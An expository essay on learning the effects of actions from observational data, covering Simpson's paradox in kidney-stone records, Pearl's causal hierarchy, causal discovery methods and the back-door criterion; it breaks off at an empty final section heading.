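# Can agents learn the consequences of their actions from observational data alone?

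## What does it mean to learn the consequences of an action?

Causal inference is the study of the effects of actions and how to learn them from data. For much of the twentieth century, the official view in statistics was that only randomised experiments could support a causal conclusion. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences had questions that experiments could not answer, so they drew causal conclusions from observational data anyway, and without proper methods they made some bad mistakes. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) describes how epidemiologists, economists, computer scientists and a few dissenting statisticians separately developed such methods, which had merged into one theory by about 2000. The theory applies to any agent, meaning anything that chooses actions to bring about an outcome, such as a doctor,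 a company or a piece of software.

The simplest way for an agent to learn what an action does is to try it many times and watch what happens. Often it can't, and has only observational data, meaning records in which nobody randomized the action to learn its effect, such as hospital files or a factory's operating logs. These records show what happened when somebody chose to take an action, and those cases may differ from the rest. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, an earlier hospital stay may help predict which patients with heart failure will die within five years, but that doesn't mean keeping such patients out of hospital would save lives.

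### Seeing an action and taking it

One standard notation starts from a single case. Suppose a patient can have treatment 0 or treatment 1. Write Y(0) for the outcome she would have under the first and Y(1) for the outcome she would have under the second. These are her potential outcomes, and the causal effect of treatment 1 rather than treatment 0 on her is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever sees both numbers, because she has one treatment or the other. Averages are more tractable. The average causal effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], compares the average outcome if everyone had treatment 1 with the average outcome if everyone had treatment 0. (The notation takes for granted that one patient's outcome does not depend on her neighbour's treatment. That is reasonable for surgery and doubtful for vaccines.)

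Computer scientists tend to use a different notation, the do-operator. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, contrasts two expressions. P(y | a) is the probability of outcome y among the cases where the action was a, which anyone with the records can calculate. P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y under an intervention, meaning that something from outside sets the action to a, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. P(y | do(a)) equals the probability that Y(a) = y, and an agent needs this quantity to decide what to do.

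### The kidney-stone records

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, reported results for 1,052 patients with kidney stones. Of these, 350 had open surgery and another 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation in which the surgeon takes the stone out through a small incision. A treatment counted as a success if, after three months, the stone had gone or what remained was smaller than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of its patients and the keyhole operation in 83%. (Most of the other patients had shockwave treatment, which did better than either at 92% and which the usual retelling leaves out.)

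The paper also gives the results by stone size, and *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reproduces this breakdown. The last column below is calculated from it.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients | Same mix of stones for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81/87 (93%) | 192/263 (73%) | 273/350 (78%) | 83% |
| Keyhole operation | 234/270 (87%) | 55/80 (69%) | 289/350 (83%) | 78% |

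Open surgery did better than the keyhole operation on both small and large stones but worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Large stones are harder to treat, and the doctors, who knew the size of each stone, mostly kept open surgery for them. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, against 23% of the keyhole patients. The 78% for open surgery is therefore an average that gives hard cases three times the weight of easy ones, while the 83% for the keyhole operation gives easy cases roughly three times the weight of hard ones.

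To compare the operations themselves, give both the same mix of patients. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, so:

- Open surgery: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 ≈ 0.83
- Keyhole operation: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 ≈ 0.78

By coincidence the two percentages almost exactly change places. With z standing for the size of the stone, the totals and the reweighted figures come from two formulas that differ in one term:

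- P(y | a) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z | a)
- P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

The first weights each size by its share among the patients who had operation a, and the second by its share among all patients. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) applies the second to this same example.

Potential outcomes give another view of the same error. In the totals, open surgery trails the keyhole operation by 4.6 points. This gap combines the effect of open surgery on the patients who had it with the difference between the two groups before anyone operated. If the rates for each stone size carry over, the open-surgery patients did 4.8 points better than they would have done with the keyhole operation. But their stones were larger, so if both groups had had the keyhole operation, the open-surgery group would have done 9.4 points worse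 than the other group. The 4.8-point benefit offsets only part of this 9.4-point disadvantage, which leaves open surgery 4.6 points behind in the totals.

Bottou (2018), in the web note *Confounding*, gives a reason to trust the split figures over the totals. The success of an operation depends on the patient's condition and on the operation, and he assumes that this dependence stays the same when doctors change how they choose between operations. On that assumption, if a hospital switched to open surgery for everybody, the split success rates of 93% and 73% would still hold, but the total of 78% would not, because it depended partly on how doctors chose before.

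### What the calculation assumes

A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables directly cause which others. Here the arrows run from stone size to treatment, from stone size to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Stone size is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome, so treatment and recovery would be correlated in the records even if the treatment did nothing. Bottou and colleagues treat each variable as a function of its direct causes plus some noise, and intervening on the treatment means replacing its function with a constant. This removes the arrow from stone size to treatment and leaves the other two unchanged.

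The substantive claims lie in the arrows that whoever drew the graph left out. This one has no second common cause of treatment and recovery. The corresponding assumption in the language of potential outcomes is unconfoundedness: among cases alike in their recorded variables, whoever chose the action chose as if at random. In symbols, the action is independent of Y(0) and Y(1) given z. For the kidney stones this means that two patients with stones of the same size had the same prospects whichever operation their doctors picked. It may well be false. Bottou's candidate for a hidden confounder, one that is not in the data, is the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could easily have swayed the choice of operation and could certainly have affected the result. Splitting the figures by surgeon as well might reverse the order a second time. (Nor is it always right to adjust for whatever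 the records happen to contain; the choice of variables has rules of its own.)

The calculation also needs overlap, which means that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each action. The hospitals met this condition, since 24% of patients with small stones and 77% of those with large ones had open surgery. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an invented clinic that does not. Its physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. Only younger patients recover under either treatment, and treatment 0 is the better of the two. If treatment 0 would cure 40% of all patients and treatment 1 would cure 30%, a software agent that watched the physicians would find recovery rates of zero under treatment 0 and 37.5% under treatment 1. It would therefore prefer the worse treatment. Adding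 the patients' ages to its log would not correct the error, because no younger patient received treatment 0 and the agent could not estimate their recovery rate under it from the data.

Both assumptions concern identification, which means showing that a causal effect would have only one possible value given the stated assumptions and unlimited data. Estimation, which means calculating a number from the finite data available, is a separate step. Pearl distinguishes the estimand, a formula derived from the assumptions, from the estimate, the number obtained by applying that formula to a sample. In the kidney stone example, the weighted average identifies the effect if unconfoundedness and overlap hold, but the estimate is less certain than the reversal suggests, partly because the keyhole figure for large stones rests on 80 operations. By a simple binomial calculation, the 5.4-point advantage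 for open surgery has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to +12 and includes zero. Records of another ten thousand such patients would make that interval much narrower but would not supply the missing information on surgeons.

### Why randomisation works

Suppose the hospitals had tossed a coin to choose each patient's operation. The toss doesn't depend on the size of the stone, so each operation would have received about the same mix of small and large ones. P(z | a) would equal P(z), the two formulas above would coincide, and the plain totals would give the right answer. The toss would also balance the surgeon's experience and even causes of recovery that nobody has thought of, and balancing these unknown causes is its main advantage over reweighting. The people who get treatment 1 are then a random sample of the whole population, so their average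 outcome estimates E[Y(1)], and the average outcome of the others estimates E[Y(0)]. In the causal graph, an arrow from the coin toss replaces every arrow that pointed into the treatment.

Chance can still put more of the hard cases in one group, but such imbalances shrink as the number of patients grows, and standard statistical methods can estimate how large they are likely to be. The coin flip determines only which operation a patient is assigned, so if some patients refuse, their choices again affect who gets which operation. With those qualifications, Hernán and colleagues rank randomisation as the best procedure for reducing the need for causal knowledge. The experimenter does not have to know what the confounders are or draw the graph.

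### Three different questions

Pearl sorts questions about actions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Questions at each level are useful, and in the kidney stone example they have different answers.

An insurer knows only that a patient had the keyhole operation and wants to know the chance that it worked. That chance is P(y | a), which is 83%. The totals give the right answer here, and reweighting them would be a mistake, because the doctor's choice of the keyhole operation is evidence that the stone was small.

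Suppose a hospital is considering using the keyhole operation for everyone and wants to know what success rate to expect. That rate is P(y | do(a)), which is 78% if stone size is the only confounder.

A patient has had the keyhole operation and it failed. Would open surgery have worked for her? Pearl writes this kind of quantity as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had the action been x, given that the action was in fact x′ and the outcome y′. It is a counterfactual: it concerns what would have happened in a particular case had a different action been taken there. Even a perfect trial leaves it open. Say a very large one found success rates of exactly 83% and 78%. Those rates are consistent with open surgery curing everyone for whom the keyhole operation fails, and also with its curing only 23% of them, since no patient in the trial had both operations. (A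 theorem makes the separation between the three levels general.)

Writers often use "counterfactual" more loosely, to mean the effect of acting, which is the second question. Hernán and colleagues class all of causal inference as "counterfactual prediction", and their example is the death rate in a whole population with and without screening for colorectal cancer. Bottou and colleagues use the word for how an advertising system would have performed, on average, under different settings, though they note that a randomised experiment can measure such averages and that statements about single units are subtler. The loose usage does little harm when the quantity is an average over many cases, but it can mislead when someone wants to know whether one particular decision caused one particular accident.

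### Agents with logs and no licence to experiment

Some agents can experiment freely. A program learning the board game Go plays itself millions of times under known rules, and a bad move does no harm. Hernán and colleagues contrast this with the systems that health and social scientists study, where the rules are only partly known and even a single experiment may be impossible.

A hospital is the clearest case. Lu and colleagues study reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by pursuing a numerical reward. They explain that medical versions usually learn from historical records because nobody wants to experiment on patients without evidence that the new treatment beats current practice. They also point out that a standard method fitted to such records goes wrong because it works with P(y | a). On the kidney-stone data, it would choose the keyhole operation.

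The same difficulty arises in an industrial plant, where each trial is riskier. A program meant to control a chemical reactor can have years of the operators' logs, but no one will let it hold a relief valve shut at high pressure to find out what happens. In the logs, open valves and dangerous pressures occur together, because operators open the valve when the pressure is climbing. A program that mistook this correlation for causation would conclude that opening the valve is dangerous.

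In markets, the obstacle to experimenting is more often money and time. Lu and colleagues give the example of trading strategies, which are costly to test with real trades. Bottou and colleagues worked on the system that places advertisements on result pages in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Each experiment there required a finished version of the proposed change and typically took a couple of months, and randomising over users and advertisers at once was probably impossible. Logs were easier to obtain but hard to interpret. Users clicked on the second advertisement on 7.5% of pages where the system had rated the first as likely to attract clicks, and on 6.2% of other pages, which made it look as if a strong first advertisement helped the one below it. But when Bottou and colleagues divided the pages by the system's rating of the second advertisement, a highly rated first advertisement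 went with fewer clicks on the second in both groups. The rates were 4.8% against 5.1% where the second advertisement's rating was low, and 15.6% against 18.1% where it was high. The likeliest common cause is what the user wanted, since people who intend to buy something click on more advertisements of every kind. The log did not record the user's intent, only the search query and scores computed from it, and Bottou and colleagues warn that unknown confounders could overturn the second conclusion as well.

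## Why can more observational data not settle the question by itself?

A longer log would have let Bottou and colleagues estimate click rates more precisely, but it still would not have recorded what any user wanted. In some cases even an endless log cannot settle the question, because two worlds where actions have different effects would produce the same log.

Suppose a machine watches a switch and a lamp. Every minute a hidden timer tosses a fair coin, U, and turns the switch on for heads (X = 1) and off for tails (X = 0), so X = U. The lamp, which is either on (Y = 1) or off (Y = 0), might work in one of two ways. In the timer world, the timer also controls the lamp, so Y = U and the switch has no effect on it. In the switch world, the switch controls the lamp, so Y = X. In both worlds, the lamp is on whenever the switch is on and off whenever it is off, and each happens half the time.

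Suppose somebody now holds the switch on. In the timer world, the lamp still follows the coin, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.5, while in the switch world it is 1. But P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the probability calculated from the log, is 1 in both worlds.

Any particular log of n minutes has probability (1/2)ⁿ in both the timer world and the switch world. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis, so an agent that starts with even odds on the two worlds will still have even odds after a million minutes. An agent may have good reason to think the switch world is more likely, since most switches do something, but that reason comes from prior knowledge rather than from the log.

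Intermediate cases are also possible. If the switch runs the lamp in a random fraction q of minutes and the timer runs it in the rest, holding the switch on lights the lamp with probability 0.5 + 0.5q, which can be anything from 0.5 to 1. In the log, we only see the lamp with the switch on in the minutes when the coin came up heads, so we can't tell what it would have done with the switch on in the other half.

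### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

A lamp that matches its switch perfectly is an extreme case, but richer observational data generally can't settle the question either. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem is about structural causal models, which are sets of functions like those Bottou and colleagues used, together with a probability distribution for the hidden noise. A complete model fixes the answer to every question at Pearl's three levels.

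Suppose one model is the true one. Doing "collapses" to seeing for that model if every model that gives the same probabilities for passive records also gives the same probabilities under every intervention. Unlimited records would then settle the effect of every action without any assumptions. The theorem is that the models for which a level collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero, which is what it means for the levels to be distinct for "almost all" models. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives the formal version, in which all models that agree on every question are encoded as a single point and sets of points are measured by ordinary volume. The exceptions have no volume, much as a line across a square has no area. A model picked at random from the whole space would be an exception with probability zero, though nothing guarantees that the true model was picked at random.

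Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a version in which the exceptions form a "meager" set, which is another mathematical sense of negligible. They also observed that there are no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing. With one action and one outcome, this is because P(y | do(x)) averages over every case, while the log contains the outcome under x only for the cases where the action was x. For the other cases, a modeller can assume any outcome under x without contradicting the log.

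The theorem covers every model that fits the records, so an agent that can rule out some of those models beforehand may still be able to identify an effect. In the kidney stone example, ruling out every common cause except stone size left a single value for the effect. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives methods for determining which effects can be identified once a causal graph is assumed. The methods are complete in the sense that if they find no formula for an effect, none exists without further assumptions.

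*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) counts how many causal models can fit the same records without such assumptions. One of its constructions can be pictured as n lamps wired in a tree, where one lamp follows a fair coin and each of the others copies another lamp. There are nⁿ⁻¹ possible trees, or a billion for ten lamps, and they all produce the same records because the lamps are always all on or all off. Forcing the lamps off one at a time would give different results for each tree, because only the forced lamp and those downstream of it go dark. In another construction, 21 variables allow 2¹⁰⁰ models with identical records. If the true model were chosen from these at random, a learner with only the records would get the effects of the interventions right with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, at any sample size.

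### Why held-out data miss the problem

Engineers usually test a machine-learning model on records held back from training. Those records come from the same source as the training data, so they can't distinguish between models that differ only under intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on error from this. Suppose two models fit the records perfectly but disagree about 40% of the possible interventions. Whatever a learner predicts, it must disagree with at least one of them on at least 20% of the interventions, and that model may be the correct one. If the two models disagree about situations that never arise without an intervention, more records of the same kind don't lower the bound.

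Khanzadeh and colleagues also ran an experiment with images of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Image-recognition networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images, but this result did not reveal how they would handle images that broke the link between colour and shape. When the researchers broke that link by editing single digits, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels for 26% of the edits, as often as colour-based labels did.

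### Logs of repeated decisions

Many agents act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation they face next. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which specifies the probability of each next state and the expected reward, given the current state and action. It requires the Markov property, which means that once the current state is known, the earlier history does not help predict what comes next. But logs with this property are not always safe to learn from.

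Bareinboim and colleagues, in their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, give the example of an invented store. Each day the stock is either full or empty, and the manager either orders more or doesn't. A hidden condition holds on 90% of days. When it holds, the manager orders only if the stock is empty, and when it doesn't, he orders only if the stock is full. The same condition also determines which choice would normally make money, and the manager makes the other choice every day. The store turns a profit only on the 10% of days when an unrelated price swing reverses the result.

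Suppose a software agent takes over the ordering and cannot see the hidden condition. The unusual rule "order when full, don't order when empty" wins on days when the condition holds and the price doesn't swing, and on days when the condition fails and the price swings. Together, these are 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of days.

| Share of days with a profit | In the manager's log | If the agent sets the order | If the agent sets the order in a rival world |
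|---|---|---|---|
| Order when full, not when empty | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| Order when empty, not when full | 10% | 18% | 10% |

The hidden condition doesn't carry over from one day to the next, so the log has the Markov property. An algorithm can therefore fit a decision process to it, and nothing in the fit shows a problem. In the fitted process, every choice earns 0.1 a day. If each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, every policy is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. (The paper's table prints 9, which doesn't match its daily reward of 0.1.) All policies tie, and the solution Bareinboim and colleagues give is to order only when the stock is empty. In use, that policy would be worth 1.8, while the best policy would be worth 8.2.

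A small change to the numbers breaks the tie in favor of the worse rule. If the price swings on 11% of the days when the hidden condition holds and 10% of the others, ordering when empty looks strictly better under the fitted process. That rule would actually make a profit on about 19% of days, while the opposite rule would do so on 81%.

The rival world in the table has the same log, but there profit depends only on the price swings, and the agent's orders have no effect on it. (For the two logs to match exactly, the paper's equation for the rival's stock needs a small correction so that, apart from chance, tomorrow's stock is full only if today's is full and the manager orders.) Bareinboim and colleagues prove the general result that, when hidden causes may link each action to its reward and to the next state, any model has a rival with the same logged transitions and rewards but different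 effects of acting. They also prove the converse, that experiments do not determine the log, so an agent that had tried every order in every state still could not work out how badly the manager had been doing.

### What experiments leave open

Randomising the action establishes its average effect but not what another action would have done in a particular case, such as that of the patient whose keyhole operation failed. Suppose that in a very large trial, half the patients given a tablet recover, and so do half of those not given it. The tablet may change nothing for anyone, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent recovery in everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Both possibilities give a 50% recovery rate in each group, however large the trial.

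*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives a rule for telling which questions have this problem. A trial reveals the separate distributions of Y(0) and Y(1), which are enough to calculate the average effect. The share of people whom the tablet harms also depends on how Y(0) and Y(1) are paired within each person, so here it could be anything from zero to one half. Attribution depends on this pairing too. If a patient took the tablet and recovered, the chance that she would have stayed ill without it is zero if the tablet does nothing and one if it reverses every patient's outcome.

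Further assumptions can close or narrow the gap. If the tablet never harms anyone, the share it helps equals the difference in recovery rates, which is zero here. Wu and Wang also discuss rank preservation, the assumption that people would rank in the same order by outcome with or without the treatment. In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) study classes of models in which every counterfactual has a single answer. In one of these classes, each outcome corresponds to exactly one value of the hidden noise, so an observer who knows the mechanism can infer the noise from the outcome and work out what would have happened under a different action. The gap also disappears when no chance is involved. If a treatment cures everyone with a certain mutation and no one else, a trial that records the mutation is enough to determine what would have happened to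 each patient. Fully deterministic models like this are among the exceptions to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

An agent that only needs the best average result can ignore this, but it matters when the agent must avoid making things worse in a particular case or is trying to learn from one failure what it should have done instead. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) addresses both problems for robot arms. A robot's records can determine how much better a grasp would do than a push on average, but not how often switching from the push to the grasp would turn a success into a failure with the same blocks and the same friction.

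### Can the causal graph be read off the data?

An assumed graph can supply information that the records lack. Causal discovery is the study of whether the graph itself can be learned from the records. Its oldest methods test for conditional independence, checking whether one variable still helps to predict another once a third is known.

In a chain of three variables, X → Y → Z, X and Z are correlated, but once Y is known, X gives no further information about Z. The same is true of the reversed chain, X ← Y ← Z, and of the fork, X ← Y → Z, in which Y is a common cause. In a collider, X → Y ← Z, X and Z are independent overall but become correlated among cases with the same Y. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, and either will stop a car from starting. Among cars that won't start, though, those with a good battery are more likely to have an empty tank.

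| Graph | X and Z in the records | Does setting X change Z? | Does setting Y change Z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Correlated, but independent given Y | Yes | Yes |
| X ← Y ← Z | Correlated, but independent given Y | No | No |
| X ← Y → Z | Correlated, but independent given Y | No | Yes |
| X → Y ← Z | Independent, but correlated given Y | No | No |

Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. The two chains and the fork are equivalent, so independence tests cannot distinguish them, even though they imply different effects of acting. Two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link. With two variables, the only thing to test is whether they are correlated, so X → Y and X ← Y are always equivalent. If every pair among five variables stays dependent whatever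 else is held fixed, 120 graphs remain, one for each possible order of the variables. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) gives the example of smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, where different arrangements of the arrows can fit the same observations.

The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour devised, shows how far the tests go. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link whenever it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. Next it looks for triples in which X and Z each have a link to Y but not to each other. If Y was not in the set that made X and Z independent, Y is a collider and both arrows point into it. A few more arrows follow because the opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop. The rest of the links stay without a direction. (How many experiments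 it would take to orient them is a separate question.)

#### Faithfulness

The algorithm assumes faithfulness, meaning that it treats every independence in the data as a fact about the graph. This assumption fails when two influences cancel out. Suppose a heating controller reads the outdoor temperature. Each degree drop outside would cool the room by a degree, but the controller turns up the furnace just enough to prevent that. The furnace's output also varies a little with the gas pressure. In the records, the outdoor temperature has no correlation with the room temperature, while the furnace's output is correlated with both. This is the pattern of a collider, a variable with two independent causes. The algorithm would therefore infer that the room temperature drives the furnace, and that turning up the furnace does not warm the room.

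Somebody designed the controller in this example to cancel the effect of the weather, and the logs of any skilled operator may contain something similar. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation has measure zero and so would be a remarkable coincidence, therefore does not apply here. Near-cancellation is also enough to make a test on a finite sample miss a real dependence. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) found in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* that models close to a violation take up a surprisingly large share of the possibilities.

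Even where faithfulness holds, it doesn't substitute for knowing the graph. Emadi considers models with no hidden common causes in which every combination of values can occur. If the graph is known, observational data determine every causal effect in these models. If the graph is unknown but faithfulness holds, the missing information can still grow, as variables are added, roughly as fast as the information needed to put all the variables in order.

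Hidden common causes make the problem harder, and the PC algorithm assumes that there are none. Even when they are possible, passive records can establish the effect of an action in one case, given faithfulness. Suppose W and V are independent of each other, both are correlated with X, and they become correlated once X is held fixed. Then neither W nor V can be an effect of X. Suppose also that W is correlated with Y but independent of it given X. If X and Y had a hidden common cause, X would be a collider between W and that cause, and holding X fixed would make W and Y correlated. But W and Y are independent given X, so X causes Y and no hidden common cause links the two. This argument needs four variables related in this way, and the switch-and-lamp log has only two.

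#### The shape of the noise

Independence tests leave much of the information in the data unused, and stronger assumptions about the mechanism can put it to use. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + N, where N is independent noise with the same distribution. The prediction error is then independent of the predictor only in the causal direction. When Y is predicted from X, the error is N, which has the same distribution at every value of X. When X is predicted from Y, the best straight-line prediction is Y/2, and its error depends on Y. If Y is 0, the error can be anything from −1 to 1, but if Y is 2, X and N must both be 1, so the error is zero.

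If X and N both followed the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the error would be independent in both directions and so would not reveal which variable is the cause. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) showed that with linear effects, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes, the data determine the entire causal graph. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery with Additive Noise Models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) extended the idea to curved relationships, which usually reveal the direction even when the noise is Gaussian, as long as the noise is simply added to the effect.

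Whether real mechanisms have this form is another matter. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Distinguishing Cause from Effect Using Observational Data*, collected 100 real pairs of variables with a known direction, such as altitude and temperature. The best of the additive-noise methods they tested got 63% right, give or take 10 points, where guessing would get 50%. An agent would want better odds than that before it opened a valve. (Language models can also propose directions from the names of the variables, but then the knowledge comes from what people have written about them.)

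#### Data from several environments

Records from more than one place or period can add information that a longer log from one place cannot, because the relationship from cause to effect can stay the same while the reverse relationship changes. Suppose X causes Y, and Y matches X 80% of the time. X is 1 in half the records at one site and in 90% of them at another. The chance that Y = 1 given X = 1 is 80% at both sites because the mechanism is the same, but the chance that X = 1 given Y = 1 rises from 80% at the first site to 97% at the second.

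In *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) introduced a method that looks for causes by comparing data from different environments. It tests every set of candidate causes and keeps those whose relationship to the outcome is the same in all environments. It then reports only the variables that appear in every set it kept. If the environments do not directly affect the outcome, the method rarely names a variable that isn't a cause. But if the environments are too similar, it can easily fail to name any variables.

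The sites also have to differ in a way that helps distinguish between the possible causes. In the switch and lamp example, a second site where the coin lands heads 90% of the time would not help. The lamp would be on more often, but it would still match the switch whether the timer or the switch controlled it. A second site would be useful if something other than the timer moved the switch there.

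#### Simulated benchmarks that gave away the answer

Real data with a known causal graph are scarce, so researchers mostly test discovery methods on simulations. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that common ways of simulating data reveal the causal order through the variables' variances. In a chain where each variable is 1.5 times the one before it plus noise with a variance of 1, the first three variances are 1, 3.25 and about 8.3, because each variable inherits the variation of its causes and adds some of its own. Sorting the variables by variance recovers the order without any causal reasoning.

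To see how much this mattered, Reisach and colleagues tried a deliberately crude method, which sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it. On the simulated data, it did about as well as NOTEARS, an influential algorithm that searches for a graph by continuous optimisation, and similar algorithms. When they rescaled all the variables to the same variance, both the crude method and the sophisticated ones did much worse. In real records, the scale is often just a choice of units. For example, recording pressure in pascals instead of bars multiplies its variance by ten billion without changing its causes.

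Rescaling the finished data does not remove every clue to the causal order. Reisach, Tami and colleagues showed in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order in Additive Noise Models* (2023) that in many simulations, variables further down the causal order are also easier to predict from all the others, and this pattern survives any change of units. In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024), Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues therefore rescaled each variable during the simulation, before it influenced the next one. This removes the variance clue completely and most of the predictability clue.

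## When is it enough to record the right variables?

A causal graph usually has to come from somebody who knows how the system works, because we can rarely tell from records which way its arrows point. Given a correct graph, a simple test shows whether a set of recorded variables is enough to determine the effect of an action. A set can pass without including every confounder, and adding variables can make it fail.

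### The back-door criterion

A path is any series of arrows that connects the action to the outcome, whichever way the arrows point. If they all point from the action towards the outcome, the path carries part of the effect. A back-door path begins with an arrow into the action, as in treatment ← stone size → recovery, and it can make the action and the outcome correlated even if the action has no effect on the outcome. Holding a variable fixed blocks any path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A collider already blocks the path, and holding it or one of its consequences fixed opens the path.

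Pearl introduced the back-door criterion in 1995. As Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, define it, a set of variables Z meets the criterion if:

- no variable in Z is a consequence of the action, and
- Z blocks every back-door path between the action and the outcome.

The effect then follows from the formula that reweighted the kidney-stone figures:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

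The adjustment formula needs both conditions because each one justifies replacing a term in an equation that holds for any graph: P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) P(z | do(a)). If Z contains no consequence of the action, setting the action doesn't change Z, so P(z | do(a)) equals P(z). If Z blocks every back-door path, then among cases with the same z, the action and the outcome are correlated only because the action affects the outcome, so P(y | do(a), z) equals P(y | a, z). The formula also needs overlap, since otherwise some of the averages would be over no cases.

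The criterion can sometimes be met without a record of the confounder itself. Suppose frailty slows a patient's recovery, and doctors choosing an operation take it into account only through a score on her chart. The back-door path is operation ← score ← frailty → recovery, and holding the score fixed blocks it, although nobody measured frailty. An agent that has everything the decision-maker looked at therefore doesn't need the hidden causes behind that information. Bottou's experienced surgeon is a harder case because the surgeon's availability affects the choice of operation directly, with no variable in between to record.

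### Variables that do harm

Adjusting for every recorded variable can make an estimate worse, and Cinelli and colleagues collect small graphs in which a single extra variable does so. In the table, X is the action, Y is the outcome, Z is a variable the analyst might adjust for, and each U is hidden. The figures come from the paper's formulas for linear effects, with every variable scaled to a variance of 1 and every arrow given a strength of 0.5.

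| Role of Z | Graph | True effect | Estimate without Z | Estimate with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | X → Y, X ← Z → Y | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Step on the way to the outcome | X → Z → Y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Collider after the action | X → Y, X → Z ← U → Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Collider before the action | X → Y, X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Cause of the action only | X → Y, Z → X, X ← U → Y | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

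When the action affects the outcome through Z, adjusting for Z removes that effect. If an operation works by preventing infections, comparing patients with equally bad infections will hide the benefit.

A collider after the action may explain a long-standing puzzle about birth weight. Smokers' babies die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, smokers' babies die less often. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do birth defects and malnutrition. A low-weight baby whose mother didn't smoke must be small for some other reason, which may be more dangerous than smoking. Comparing babies of the same weight therefore makes smoking look protective.

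A collider can come before the action, so adjusting only for variables settled before the action, as textbooks often advise, can still introduce bias. Suppose researchers study pairs of friends to learn whether one person's civic engagement increases the other's. Friendship is a collider because it depends on both people's traits. Studying only friends can therefore make those traits correlated, and the two people's engagement too, even if neither person influences the other.

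Sometimes the estimate is biased whether or not a variable is included. If Z in the fourth graph also affects Y directly, leaving Z out keeps one back-door path open, and including it opens another. If the other arrows each have a strength of 0.5, including Z gives the smaller error only when its direct effect on Y is above about 0.27, and the graph alone doesn't show the size of that effect.

The last row of the table is the least intuitive. Suppose the machine needed for keyhole surgery breaks down on random days. Some of the variation in treatment then comes from the breakdowns, which do not bias the comparison, and some comes from a hidden confounder. Comparing only patients treated on days when the machine worked removes the variation from breakdowns, so the confounder accounts for more of what is left. This raises the error from 0.25 to 0.33. If the arrow from Z to X had a strength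 of 0.8, the error would be 0.69. Such a variable is called an instrument: it affects the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. An instrument is valuable if used in a way other than adjustment.

Adjusting for some variables changes the precision of the estimate but not its bias. Adjusting for a variable that affects only the outcome usually makes the estimate more precise, while adjusting for one that affects only the action makes it less precise. Even adjusting for a consequence of the action causes no bias if that consequence is connected to the outcome only through the action, so the back-door criterion, which excludes all consequences of the action, is slightly stricter than necessary.

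The fork X ← Z → Y and the chain X → Z → Y can fit the same records, so an analyst can't tell from the data alone whether Z is a common cause of X and Y or a step between them. Adjusting for Z gives the right answer in the fork but hides the whole effect of X on Y in the chain.

### Calculating the adjusted difference

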